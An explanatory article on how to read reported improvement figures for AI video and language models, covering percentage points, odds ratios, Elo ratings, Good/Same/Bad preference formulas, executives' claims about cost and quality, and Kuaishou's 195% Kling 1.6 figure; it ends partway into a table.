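# Reported rates of improvement in AI video and model quality, and how far they can be checked

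## What it means to say a model improved by a given percentage

AI video generators are programs that turn a written description, a picture or an existing clip into new footage. Companies such as Google, Luma, Runway and ByteDance release new versions every few months and usually announce each as an improvement on the last. Developers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, do the same. The announcement may give a percentage, a multiple ("4x faster"), a place on a public ranking, or only an adjective.

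A percentage compares two amounts of the same thing, such as seconds, dollars, test questions or votes. "The model is 50% better" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure. Even then, the same change can be expressed as several quite different percentages, all of them correct.

### Quality, and the things that have units

Luma's *Ray3.14 is here* (2026), a typical launch announcement, reports that at 720p the new video model runs four times faster than its predecessor, Ray3, and costs a third as much. The model also generates 1080p video directly and can modify clips of up to 18 seconds. Customers could check most of these claims by timing the model and looking at their bills. The announcement describes quality only as "best ever". When Google (2026) added its Omni model to the video editor Vids, it promised "higher quality" and "significant improvements over previous models"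 but also named no measure.

Price, speed, resolution and clip length all have a unit and a natural zero, so percentages work on them. A 30-second clip is twice as long as a 15-second one. But the percentage depends on how the change is expressed. Google cut the price of its Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash model by roughly 30%, to $0.07 per second of video, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). A dollar therefore buys about 43% more video. When Google's Veo 2 raised the maximum resolution from 1080p to 4K, as Fortune (2024) reported, the picture's height doubled and its pixel count quadrupled.

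Quality has no zero or unit, but people can usually say which of two clips they prefer, and that gives an order. In its international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls a quantity that allows ranking but no arithmetic an *ordinal quantity*. Its examples include octane numbers and a zero-to-five scale of abdominal pain. The entry adds that "differences and ratios of ordinal quantities have no physical meaning."

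A model's rank on a leaderboard is ordinal in this sense. On 25 November 2026 the Chinese company Sand.ai launched a video model, MAGI-2, and two Chinese news reports that day cited the same leaderboard, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. 界面's *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2，1080P每秒0.5元* (2026) put the model first in the world, while *视频生成模型 MAGI-2 正式发布* (杨, 2026) put it second. Neither rank shows whether the neighbouring model is nearly identical or far behind. 界面 also reports that MAGI-2's price of 0.5 yuan per second is a tenth of the price of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, but this ratio compares prices and doesn't measure quality.

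Launch posts often report gains in speed alongside gains in test scores, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a general-purpose model, reports that Astra takes about 47% less time per task than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use (roughly 40 minutes against 75). The 47% refers only to time. The score on the same test rose from 65.7% to 72.6%.

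Developers and testers mostly measure quality itself either by giving the model tasks and counting how many it gets right, or by showing people two outputs and counting votes. For general models, researchers have also tried to get a real unit by measuring the length of task a model can finish. A score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, has a zero (no tasks solved) and a unit (one task), so "50% more tasks solved" is a meaningful statement about the benchmark. It doesn't follow that the model is 50% more capable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and somebody chose the mix.

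### One change in a score, several percentages

Suppose a model succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and its successor succeeds on 90. The success rate rises by 10 percentage points, which is a 12.5% gain relative to the old rate. Failures fall by half, from 20 to 10. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rise from 4 to 9, which makes them 2.25 times as high.

Medical statisticians have used the same measures for decades, under the names risk difference, risk ratio and odds ratio. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical evidence, warn that a ratio means little without the starting risk. A treatment that cuts a risk by a quarter may take it from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. They also warn against reading odds as probabilities. If a new model raises the success rate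 from 80% to 90%, it has 2.25 times the odds of success but is only 1.125 times as likely to succeed.

Higgins and colleagues explain that switching between counting successes and counting failures only reverses the sign of the point difference and inverts the odds ratio. Relative changes, however, can differ greatly in size depending on which is counted. If a model goes from 8 to 9 successes on ten tasks, its successes rise by 12.5% and its failures fall by 50%, so a company that wants a large number will prefer to report the fall in failures. When the starting score is low, it will prefer to report the rise in successes, because going from 2% to 4% doubles the successes but removes only about 2% of the failures.

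The choice of form can even change which of two improvements is larger. In the OpenAI announcement, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing tasks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%.

| Form | Calculation | 80% to 90% | Terminal-Bench Science | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
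|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | new score minus old | 10 | 42.2 | 14.6 |
| Relative gain | point change ÷ old score | 12.5% | 188% | 18% |
| Error reduction | fall in failures ÷ old failures | 50% | 54% | 86% |
| Odds ratio | new odds ÷ old odds | 2.25 | 6.3 | 8.3 |

The science test shows a much bigger improvement than the mathematics test by points and relative gain, but a much smaller one by errors and odds. Both pairs of measures are valid, but points and relative gain show how many more tasks the model now completes, while errors and odds show how much of the remaining failure it has removed.

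Shannin and Brumback (2022), in *Death or survival, which you measure may affect conclusions*, found the same reversal in early figures on COVID-19 deaths. Among patients in their forties, 0.9% died in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico. Among those in their sixties, the rates were 10.6% and 25.3%. The gap between the countries is larger for the younger group when measured as a ratio of death rates (8.3 against 2.4), but larger for the older group when measured in percentage points (14.7 against 6.6). Shannin and Brumback also proved that if one of two improvements is larger in both the relative change in successes and the relative change in failures, it is also larger in point difference and odds ratio. A reader can therefore check whether a comparison depends on the choice of measure by calculating only the two relative changes. For four rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, all the measures give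 the same ranking five times in six.

Their main advice is to publish the underlying rates, from which anyone can work out the rest. Developers don't always do so. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that the model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements presented as fact) than its predecessor on prompts about subjects like medicine and law, but gave neither model's error rate. The reduction could mean a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. A user would notice the first change far more readily.

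When the starting score is low, a small change in it can greatly change the relative gain. On OpenAI's test of recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. OpenAI says in a footnote that Sol's score was low because of a limit on the number of steps, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is only 3.4 times that higher figure. The gap in percentage points changes much less, from 33.5 to 27.5.

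Error reduction is less reliable near the top of the scale because it assumes that a perfect score is possible. OpenAI notes that some of the vulnerabilities in that set may not be exploitable under the test's rules, in which case some of the remaining failures are due to the test. Both error reduction and odds also assume that each task ends in either success or failure. OSWorld 2.0 awards partial credit, so converting its 72.6% score to odds does not give the odds of completing a task.

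As a rule of thumb, Higgins and colleagues suggest counting whichever outcome is rarer. For a model that fails one time in ten, that means counting failures. This also suits users, because someone who generates a hundred clips and throws away ten instead of twenty has halved the waste.

"50% better" can therefore mean several things. If the old model scored 80% on a test, a 50% relative gain would require a score of 120%, which is impossible. Halving the errors would raise the score to 90%, while increasing the odds of a correct answer by 50% would raise it to about 86%. If the developer means that judges preferred the new model 50% more often than the old one, the new model won 60% of the comparisons, but its test score can't be calculated from that result.

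### Paired votes and the Elo formula

Much of what makes a video good can't be checked against a correct answer, so testers ask people to compare videos. A judge sees two outputs from the same prompt and picks one. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means that the two models are level. Some developers instead collect votes of "better", "same" and "worse" and publish a ratio of those, which is a different number. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the method for a public website where visitors compare chatbots, and video leaderboards use the same approach.

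With dozens of models, a table of every pairing is unwieldy. Testers therefore compress the votes into one rating per model, on a scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings, *d*, predicts the odds that the higher-rated model wins a vote: the odds are 10 to the power *d*/400. Turning odds into a probability gives the usual formula:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

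A rating gap of 100 points predicts a win rate of 64%, a gap of 200 predicts 76%, and a gap of 400 predicts 91%, or odds of ten to one. A gap of 10 points predicts 51.4%, a difference most viewers would never notice. The gap can be calculated from results as 400 times the base-10 logarithm of wins divided by losses, so a win rate of 60% corresponds to about 70 points.

If testers update Elo ratings one vote at a time, the order of the votes affects the result. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this by also fitting all the votes at once with an older statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, and counts each tie as half a win for both sides. The treatment of ties changes the size of the lead. If a new model wins 40 votes in 100, loses 20 and ties 40, counting ties as half gives it a 60% win rate and a lead of 70 points.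 Dropping the ties gives 67% and 120 points.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, rated 116 chatbots using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They set the average rating at 1000 and call that value "only a reference point". The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating changes no prediction. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) makes the same point about arena-style scores, where the operator shifts the whole scale to give a chosen reference model a chosen score.

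A percentage change in Elo is meaningless because the scale, like Celsius, has an arbitrary zero, so only differences between ratings carry information. Runway (2025) reported "1,247 Elo points" for its Gen-4.5 video model at launch. Its lead over a rival rated 1,200 would be 47 points, or 3.9% of the rival's rating. Subtracting 1,000 from every model's rating would turn the same lead into 23.5%, but viewers would still prefer Gen-4.5 in about 57% of comparisons.

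A percentage increase in odds also needs to be converted to a win rate. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for the model and other formatting. Between two otherwise evenly matched chatbots, that is a win rate of 54%, or a difference of about 30 Elo points.

A win rate also measures how often people prefer a model's output, but not how strongly. A model whose clips are always very slightly sharper could win almost every vote, while one whose clips are far better half the time and slightly worse the other half would win only half.

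### Per generation and per year

"Twice as good as the last model" compares a model with its predecessor, and the time between models varies. Google announced Veo 2 seven months after Veo, according to Fortune. ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 and Seedance 2.5 about five and a half months later, on 31 July, according to Magic Hour's *AI video model release tracker (2026)*. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) appeared about 19 months after the original Sora of February 2024. Version numbers don't provide a standard unit of progress either, because each company decides what counts as a new version.

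Converting a gain to a yearly rate requires the number of months between releases, *m*. Elo gains add, so the yearly figure is the gain multiplied by 12/*m*. Ratios compound, so an error rate, price or odds ratio that changes by a factor of *r* between releases changes by a factor of *r* to the power 12/*m* over a year. The table applies two invented gains to the real intervals between releases.

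| Releases | Interval | +100 Elo per generation | Errors halved per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 | 5.6 months | +216 a year | 78% fewer a year |
| Veo to Veo 2 | 7 months | +171 a year | 70% fewer a year |
| Sora to Sora 2 | 19 months | +63 a year | 35% fewer a year |

Gains in percentage points convert poorly to annual rates because scores can't exceed 100%. If a score rises from 80% to 90% in 5.6 months, a straight-line projection puts it at over 101% a year after the start. Assuming instead that the error rate halves every 5.6 months gives 95.5%, which is possible.

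When releases in a model series are unevenly spaced, averaging the yearly rates of improvement between them gives short gaps too much weight. Suppose a model gains 60 Elo points in six months and another 60 over the next eighteen. The yearly rates are 120 and 40 points, which average to 80. But the model gained 120 points in two years, so its actual rate was 60 points a year.

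## What lab leaders claim, and what a claim must state before it can be checked

Leaders of AI companies often give rates of improvement in a sentence or two in a talk, an interview or a post on X, without the supporting scores. To check such a claim, an outsider needs to know what was measured, by whom, on which tasks, over what period and against which baseline (the older or rival model), as well as what result would disprove it. The eight claims below, four about video and four about general-purpose models, date from February 2025 to July 2026.

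### Musk's films and the "GPT-3.5 moment"

Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the video generator Grok Imagine. On 6 October 2025 Musk wrote on X that Grok would make a movie that is "at least watchable" before the end of 2026 and "really good movies in 2027", according to Ganguly's *Grok will make a watchable movie before the end of next year*. In mid-December he posted that "Grok Imagine is radically better now" (LatestLY, *‘Grok Imagine Radically Better Now’*, 2025). Users replied with clips that they thought showed better physics and motion than in July. Musk didn't specify an earlier version, prompts or a measure, so it's hard to imagine an observation that would contradict the December post.

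Musk made a much more definite promise on 22 July 2026, days after Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey* opened. He wrote that Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey" before the end of the year. The post, quoted in BASENOR's *Elon Musk Teases Grok 'Imagine' Feature in New Video* (2026), also promised that the film would be historically accurate.

Grok Imagine's account posted the seven-minute Episode 1 on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, notes that the post didn't give the total number of episodes. No second episode appears in news coverage up to early December. A 90-minute film would take 13 episodes of that length, and less than four weeks of the year remain. The prediction hasn't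 failed yet, and anyone will be able to check it on 1 January.

"Watchable" is harder to settle because Musk never said who would judge. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes replies on X that mocked the episode's abrupt cuts and plastic-looking characters, and some that called it a good step forward, but people who reply to Musk's posts aren't a representative audience. A prediction that half of a test audience would watch to the end would have been easy to check.

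It's also unclear what "Grok will make" means. Loupia (2026) reports in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* that the director Dev Walker and the company Wonder Studios edited the episode together from Grok Imagine clips of about 15 seconds. Seven minutes requires at least 28 such clips. If a full-length version appears in December, Musk and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether Grok made the film or people made it using Grok's footage.

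On the launch page for its video model Sora 2, dated 30 September 2025, OpenAI called the original Sora of February 2024 "the GPT‑1 moment for video" and Sora 2 "what we think may be the GPT‑3.5 moment". Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, repeated the comparison in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. GPT-1 was OpenAI's first GPT language model, released in 2018, and GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT in 2022. Taken literally, the comparison means that video improved as much in 19 months as text did in four years, but there is no common scale for measuring improvement in both.

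OpenAI supported its comparison of Sora 2 with earlier models by giving examples, not scores. It said that in earlier models a missed basketball shot might teleport into the hoop, while in Sora 2 the ball would rebound off the backboard. This could easily be tested by giving Sora 2 and an earlier model the same 100 prompts in which a player misses, then counting the rebounds. OpenAI published no such count, though it said that the model "makes plenty of mistakes".

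### Prices and other figures for general models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months". As evidence, he cited a 150-fold fall in the price per token (a word or part of a word) between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

Altman's figure of a 150-fold fall in price probably refers to GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o that OpenAI released in July 2024. At OpenAI's public prices, GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million of output, while GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents and 60 cents at launch. Input therefore became 200 times cheaper and output 100 times cheaper, and 150 is halfway between. GPT-4o itself launched at $5 per million tokens of input, only a sixfold fall from GPT-4.

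OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, used the output prices in a talk on 4 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026) reports that he compared $60 for GPT-4 with 60 cents for GPT-4o, though 60 cents again looks like the price of the mini version. If so, both leaders had the prices roughly right but named the wrong model. Altman's rule also requires the cheaper model to be as good as the old one, which can't be checked from prices alone.

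Taylor said that quality had risen 50% over the same 18 months, on "human evaluation benchmarks". It isn't clear whether people voted on answers or the model was scored on a test. The quality claim can't be checked, unlike the price claim in the same sentence, which a reader can quickly compare with a price list.

In 2026 Altman gave a much larger figure. According to TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, a summary of a talk, he said the cost "to get the same answer to a hard problem" fell about 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4. An AI-written news page, gentic.news (2026), reports that Altman posted the same figure on 19 April and gives the interval as roughly 16 months.

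Cost per answer is a better measure than price per token, because models differ in how many tokens they use. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model writes five times as many tokens, the cost per answer only halves. Altman didn't say which problem he meant, which matters because savings vary from one problem to another and a speaker can pick a flattering example.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in spring 2025 that AI model performance was "doubling every 6 months" (Laptop Mag, *Microsoft CEO brags, AI model performance is "doubling every 6 months"*). Test scores can't keep doubling, because they stop at 100%. Speed or the number of tasks completed per dollar could double every six months, but a reader has to guess whether Nadella meant either.

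Microsoft is more precise about hardware. At its 2026 developer conference, it reported a "1.4x performance-per-watt gain" from running its own models on its Maia 200 chip (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). An engineer with the chips, the models and a power meter could test that claim.

### The six questions, claim by claim

| Statement | Measure | Baseline | Tasks | Who measured | Period | What would show it false |
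|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Feb 2025: cost of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year | Price per token | GPT-4, in the example | None | OpenAI sets the prices | 12 months | A clearly smaller fall at equal quality |
| Nadella, spring 2025: performance doubles every six months | "Performance" | None | None | Unknown | 6 months | Nothing, without a measure |
| OpenAI, Sept 2025: Sora 2 may be the "GPT-3.5 moment" for video | None | Original Sora, and language models by analogy | Sample clips | OpenAI | 19 months | Nothing |
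| Musk, Oct 2025: a watchable film by the end of 2026, really good ones in 2027 | Viewers' opinion | Not needed | A film of unknown length | No judge | To the end of 2026 and 2027 | No film by the deadline; otherwise open to argument |
| Musk, Dec 2025: Grok Imagine "radically better" | None | Unclear | None | Musk | Unclear | Nothing |
| Taylor, Mar 2026: 100 times cheaper, 50% better | Price per token; unknown for quality | GPT-4 | None | Unknown for quality | 18 months | Price lists, for the cost; nothing, for the quality |
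| Altman, Apr 2026: same answer 1,000 times cheaper | Cost per answer | o1 | One unknown problem | OpenAI | About 16 months | A much smaller saving, if outsiders knew the problem |
| Musk, July 2026: a full-length *Odyssey* by the end of 2026 | Whether the film exists | Not needed | The *Odyssey* | Anyone | To the end of 2026 | No such film by the deadline |

The *Odyssey* promise does best because it needs no baseline or score. Price claims come next. "Radically better" fails on nearly every question.

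Even a claim with a date also needs a defined measure. In the talk about the 1,000-fold saving, Altman predicted that by "maybe late 2028" more of the world's cognitive capacity would be inside data centres than outside them. There is no agreed unit for cognitive capacity, so people in 2029 could have the same evidence and still disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Similarly, Musk said in July 2025 that Grok 4 was "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously" (quoted in Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*), but he didn't name an exam on which to compare the students with the model.

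One more sentence would make most vague claims checkable. For example, Musk could have written that viewers would prefer the December version of Grok Imagine to the July version in at least 70% of blind comparisons on a published list of prompts. An outside tester could then have checked whether this was true, provided both versions were still available.

### Why outsiders often can't repeat the comparison

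Even a well-specified claim can be impossible to check without the prompts and the failed attempts. OpenAI published several Sora 2 prompts, including one for a five-second shot of a dragon that specifies lenses, filters, colours, sounds and camera movements. But it didn't say how many attempts each clip took. If a model gets a difficult shot right one time in five, ten attempts will produce at least one good clip about 89% of the time. A model that succeeds one time in twenty will still produce one about 40% of the time. An impressive clip could therefore come from either model, even though the first is four times as reliable.

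Lab leaders also talk about models that only their own staff can run. Outsiders can't test these models until they are released, and the company may have changed them by then.

A model can change after release and keep the same name. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models the company is withdrawing, includes two dated versions of Sora 2, from 6 October and 8 December 2025, as well as the plain name "sora-2". Two people who report testing "Sora 2" may therefore have tested different versions. Developers can avoid this problem by using a dated version, but app users generally get whatever version the company is running that day.

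The largest obstacle is the withdrawal of older models, which can happen quickly. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. The February 2024 model that OpenAI used as its baseline was never generally available, but the public could use a later and faster version, Sora 1 Turbo. OpenAI removed Sora 1 for American users on 13 March 2026, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, a notice on its community forum. Americans therefore had about five and a half months to run the two generations side by side.

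Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora altogether. It shut the app and website on 26 April and the API, through which other firms' software could use the model, on 24 September. The withdrawal list gives no replacement. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says the company will permanently delete users' Sora data after any final period for exporting it. People can still show judges old Sora clips next to clips from newer models, but nobody outside OpenAI can now give Sora 2 a new prompt, which the basketball test requires.

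Sora's closure doesn't show that Sora 2 was worse than OpenAI had claimed. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading companies were short of it. The newsletter article *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted the resources for more profitable work. The one complaint about quality is in Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026), where industry sources said that Sora had been lagging behind competing models. They were comparing it with rivals in 2026, not with its predecessor, as OpenAI's launch claim did. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that the name may return, but a new model with that name wouldn't restore the old baseline.

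General models have the same problem. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI withdrew the remaining versions of GPT-4, the first version of GPT-4o, and o1. Altman's two cost claims had used these models as baselines and examples. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-3.5 Turbo that day, the closest match to the language model in the Sora comparison. A newer version of OpenAI's list gives end dates of 11 December for GPT-5 and o3, and 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o mini. A tester can therefore still run GPT-4o mini for a few weeks, but can no longer run GPT-4, the model it would have to match.

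OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, although it gave only three for GPT-4o mini and the last versions of GPT-4o. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. That may help a business whose software depends on an old model, but an independent tester would need to know in advance which baselines will matter. Old prices remain on record after a model is gone, so claims about cost can be checked for longer than claims about quality.

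### What leaders know, and a forecast that came true early

Lab leaders see training runs, internal tests and unfinished models months before the public does, so they may be right about something that nobody else can check yet. In a May 2025 interview, *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described "promising ideas that we're cooking up" for later versions of Gemini.

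Lab leaders don't always boast. In the same interview, Hassabis called the hype about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, "sort of overblown", and put AGI on a "5 to 10 year timescale". Hassabis said anyone could find an obvious flaw in a chatbot within minutes, such as a high-school maths problem it couldn't solve, whereas a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in real AGI. Somebody could run that as a rough test. About a year and a half later, the description of chatbots was out of date, because GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems.

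Costs fell faster than Altman's tenfold rule predicted. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its small model GPT-5.6 Luna performed comparably to the leading models of a year earlier at roughly 6% of the cost per task, about a 17-fold fall in a year. Around the start of August, Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* calculated that the cost of GPT-5.4's level of performance had fallen 13-fold in four months. The newsletter had earlier estimated a 1,000-fold fall over 18 months for GPT-4's level, which it defined as a fixed rating on a public voting site. Altman's essay left out this method of choosing a score and then finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date.

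To compare these figures, the table below converts each of them to a yearly rate by compounding.

| Claim or estimate | Fall in cost | Months | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's rule | 10-fold | 12 | 10-fold |
| OpenAI, Luna against year-old models | 17-fold | 12 | 17-fold |
| Taylor, GPT-4 to "GPT-4o" | 100-fold | 18 | 22-fold |
| Altman, GPT-4 to "GPT-4o" | 150-fold | about 16 | 43-fold |
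| Latent Space, GPT-4's level | 1,000-fold | 18 | 100-fold |
| Altman, o1 to GPT-5.4 | 1,000-fold | about 16 | about 180-fold |
| Latent Space, GPT-5.4's level | 13-fold | 4 | about 2,200-fold |

The last rate comes from only four months and a large price cut, so it is a poor guide to a whole year. The others range from 10 to 180, partly because they measure different things (price per token, cost per task, the cost of one answer). None is below the rate in Altman's rule, but most come from OpenAI or its executives, who could choose which models to compare.

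OpenAI also sets its own prices, so it could help its chief executive's forecast come true by accepting a smaller profit. That probably doesn't explain the fall in 2026. Altman's rule of a tenfold fall per year implies a little over a twofold fall in four months, but Latent Space found a 13-fold fall. Even if thinner margins accounted for a factor of two, the remaining 6.5-fold fall would be about three times what the rule predicted.

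## Developers' own side-by-side tests and the Kling 195 percent figure

On 19 December 2024 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou released version 1.6 of its video model, Kling. Pandaily's *Kuaishou KLING 1.6 Model Releases* reports that the company's internal evaluations found an "overall effect improvement of 195%" over Kling 1.5. The figure applied to the high-quality 1080p mode and, it seems, to image-to-video, the task of animating a still picture. (Pandaily writes "graphic video", probably a literal translation of the Chinese term.) Unlike most of the lab leaders' claims, this one includes a baseline, a task and a tester, but not what Kuaishou measured.

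Kuaishou's later publications suggest that "195% better" means judges preferred the new model roughly two times out of three. Most readers would take the figure to mean nearly three times as good.

### The wording, and what resellers did with it

In Chinese, "rose by 195%" (提升195%) and "rose to 195%" (提升至195%) differ by one character. Pandaily doesn't quote the Chinese. AI Speed Box's *Kling 1.6 Update* (2024), a page of links and news about AI tools, carries a translation of Kling's release note that includes the phrase "an overall 195% performance improvement over the KLING 1.5 model". This wording and Pandaily's both suggest "by", but both are translations. Even if the Chinese did say "by", the writer may have been loosely describing a ratio of 195%.

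The translated release note mentions neither image-to-video nor an internal evaluation. This may explain why WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to other companies' models, attached the 195% figure to different versions of Kling. One post gave it for the text-to-video model, another for a version that combines several pictures, and a third for the cheaper Standard mode. Only WaveSpeedAI's product page, *Kling 1.6 I2V Pro*, matches the claim as Pandaily reported it.

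Two other resellers were more careful. Pollo AI's *Kling 1.6* limited the figure to image-to-video, but stated it as fact. PiAPI's *Kling 1.6 Model through Kling API* wrote that Kuaishou "has claimed" the figure, and said PiAPI had run its own comparisons of the two versions.

### How a Good/Same/Bad test works

Video developers commonly compare models with a Good/Same/Bad test, or GSB. The Kling team described its procedure in September 2025, when Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Kling-Avatar*, presented a model that makes a portrait speak or sing along with a recording. They assembled 375 cases, each with a picture, a recording and written instructions. Kling-Avatar and a rival model each made a video for every case. Three people independently compared the two videos and marked Kling's as better (good), equal (same) or worse (bad), and the majority decided the label. The team then counted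 the labels and calculated

score = (G + S) / (B + S)

If the two models are equally good, G equals B and the score is 100%. A score of 195% is therefore 95 percentage points above parity, and a score below 100% means the judges preferred the rival.

Ties count in both the numerator and the denominator, so they pull the score towards 100%. If judges rate half of the cases as ties, the score can't exceed 200%, even if the new model never loses.

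Ding, Liu and colleagues mistakenly describe the score as a "proportion of cases" in which their model was better or not worse. A proportion can't exceed 1, and their model scored 2.39 against ByteDance's OmniHuman-1. If a new model gets 60 good, 20 same and 20 bad votes, it is at least as good in 80% of cases, but its Kling score is 200%.

Other developers also collect wins, losses and ties, but they don't all use the same formula. *Reg-DPO* (2025) uses Kling's. *RewardDance* (2025), which tests video models on 300 prompts, subtracts losses from wins and divides by all the votes, so zero means parity. *TeleBoost* (2026) counts a tie as half a win, which gives an ordinary win rate.

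Two papers from 2026 provide real votes that anyone can use to compare the formulas. In *SmartDirector* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 30 people compared 500 pairs of videos made by the SmartDirector system and a commercial rival, Dreamina. On overall quality, about 63% of the votes favoured SmartDirector, 16% were neutral and 21% favoured Dreamina. *Vorch-Human* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison with 104 good, 1,248 same and 76 bad votes. Both papers use the net margin, as *RewardDance* does.

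| Formula | Who uses it | Parity | 60 / 20 / 20 (invented) | SmartDirector | Vorch-Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (G+S)/(B+S) | Kling team, *Reg-DPO* | 100% | 200% | 214% | 102% |
| G/B | The usual meaning of "win-loss ratio" | 100% | 300% | 300% | 137% |
| (G+½S)/(G+S+B), the win rate | *TeleBoost* | 50% | 70% | 71% | 51% |
| (G−B)/(G+S+B), the net margin | *RewardDance*, Zhang and colleagues, Ding, Yu and colleagues | 0% | 40% | 42% | 2% |

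The formulas can give very different results for the same Vorch-Human votes. Judges saw no difference in 87% of the comparisons, yet a company could divide 104 by 76 and report that the model was 37% better. Several of these papers call their result a "GSB" score or metric, so readers have to look up both formulas before comparing "GSB 0.4" in one paper with "GSB 2.0" in another.

### What 195% probably means

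Neither Pandaily nor the translated release note gives a formula for the 195%, so applying the Kling team's formula to it is an inference, though there is decent evidence for it. Four months later, Kuaishou's *Kling AI Advances to the 2.0 Era* (2025) gave percentages of a similar size for Kling 2.0, named the GSB method and called the figures win-loss ratios. The Kling team also used (G+S)/(B+S) in three technical reports between September 2025 and March 2026. And 195% can't be a win rate or a net margin, since neither can exceed 100%.

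If Kuaishou did use the formula, a score of 195% with no ties means about 66 wins and 34 losses in every 100 comparisons, a win rate of 66%. With ties, the same score requires a higher win rate, because ties lower the score. At the other extreme, with no losses, 195% means about 49 wins and 51 ties, a win rate of 74% when each tie counts as half a win. In general, a Kling score of *R* (here 1.95) implies a win rate between *R*/(1+*R*) and 1 − 1/(2*R*). For 195%, this range corresponds to an Elo lead of roughly 115 to 185 points.

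If "win-loss ratio" instead had its usual meaning, wins divided by losses, 66% would be the highest possible win rate, and ties would bring it closer to 50%.

The literal reading is also possible. A score 195% above parity would be 295% on the Kling scale, which corresponds to a win rate of 75% to 83%. Or Kuaishou may have measured something else, such as the share of clips that judges found usable, which would have risen by 195% if it went from 20% to 59%.

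The closest published parallel is *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), in which the Kling team compared a new avatar model with its own predecessor on 300 cases. The overall score was 1.73, or 173%, so 195% for a new generation is an unremarkable result on this scale. The judges also scored separate aspects of the videos:

| Aspect | KlingAvatar 2.0 against Kling-Avatar |
|---|---|
| Overall | 1.73 |
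| Following the text | 3.73 |
| Expressive movement | 2.47 |
| Quality of movement | 1.13 |
| Visual quality | 0.89 |
| Match of face and lips to speech | 0.80 |

The judges preferred the older model on lip movements and visual quality, despite the claim of "enhanced visual clarity" in the report's abstract. A user who wanted a talking head with convincing lip movements might have been better off with the older model. Kling 1.6 could have similar losses that its single figure does not show.

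The 195% figure is also less precise than it looks. Pandaily doesn't report how many cases were compared, but the tests in the Kling team's technical reports used between 150 and 375. With 300 cases and no ties, the 95% margin of error around a score of 195% runs from about 155% to 250%. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but another 300 cases could easily have produced 175% or 220%.

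### The figures for Kling 2.0 and 2.5

After version 1.6, Kuaishou published comparisons with rivals' models rather than with its own previous model. Its April 2025 release reports image-to-video win-loss ratios for Kling 2.0 of 182% against Google's Veo 2 and 178% against Runway's Gen-4. *Kling AI Launches 2.5 Turbo Video Model* (Kuaishou, 2025), published that September, reports six ratios from "a blind test with professionals". The last column of the table assumes the Kling formula, which neither release states.

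| Model | Task | Compared with | Published figure | Implied win rate |
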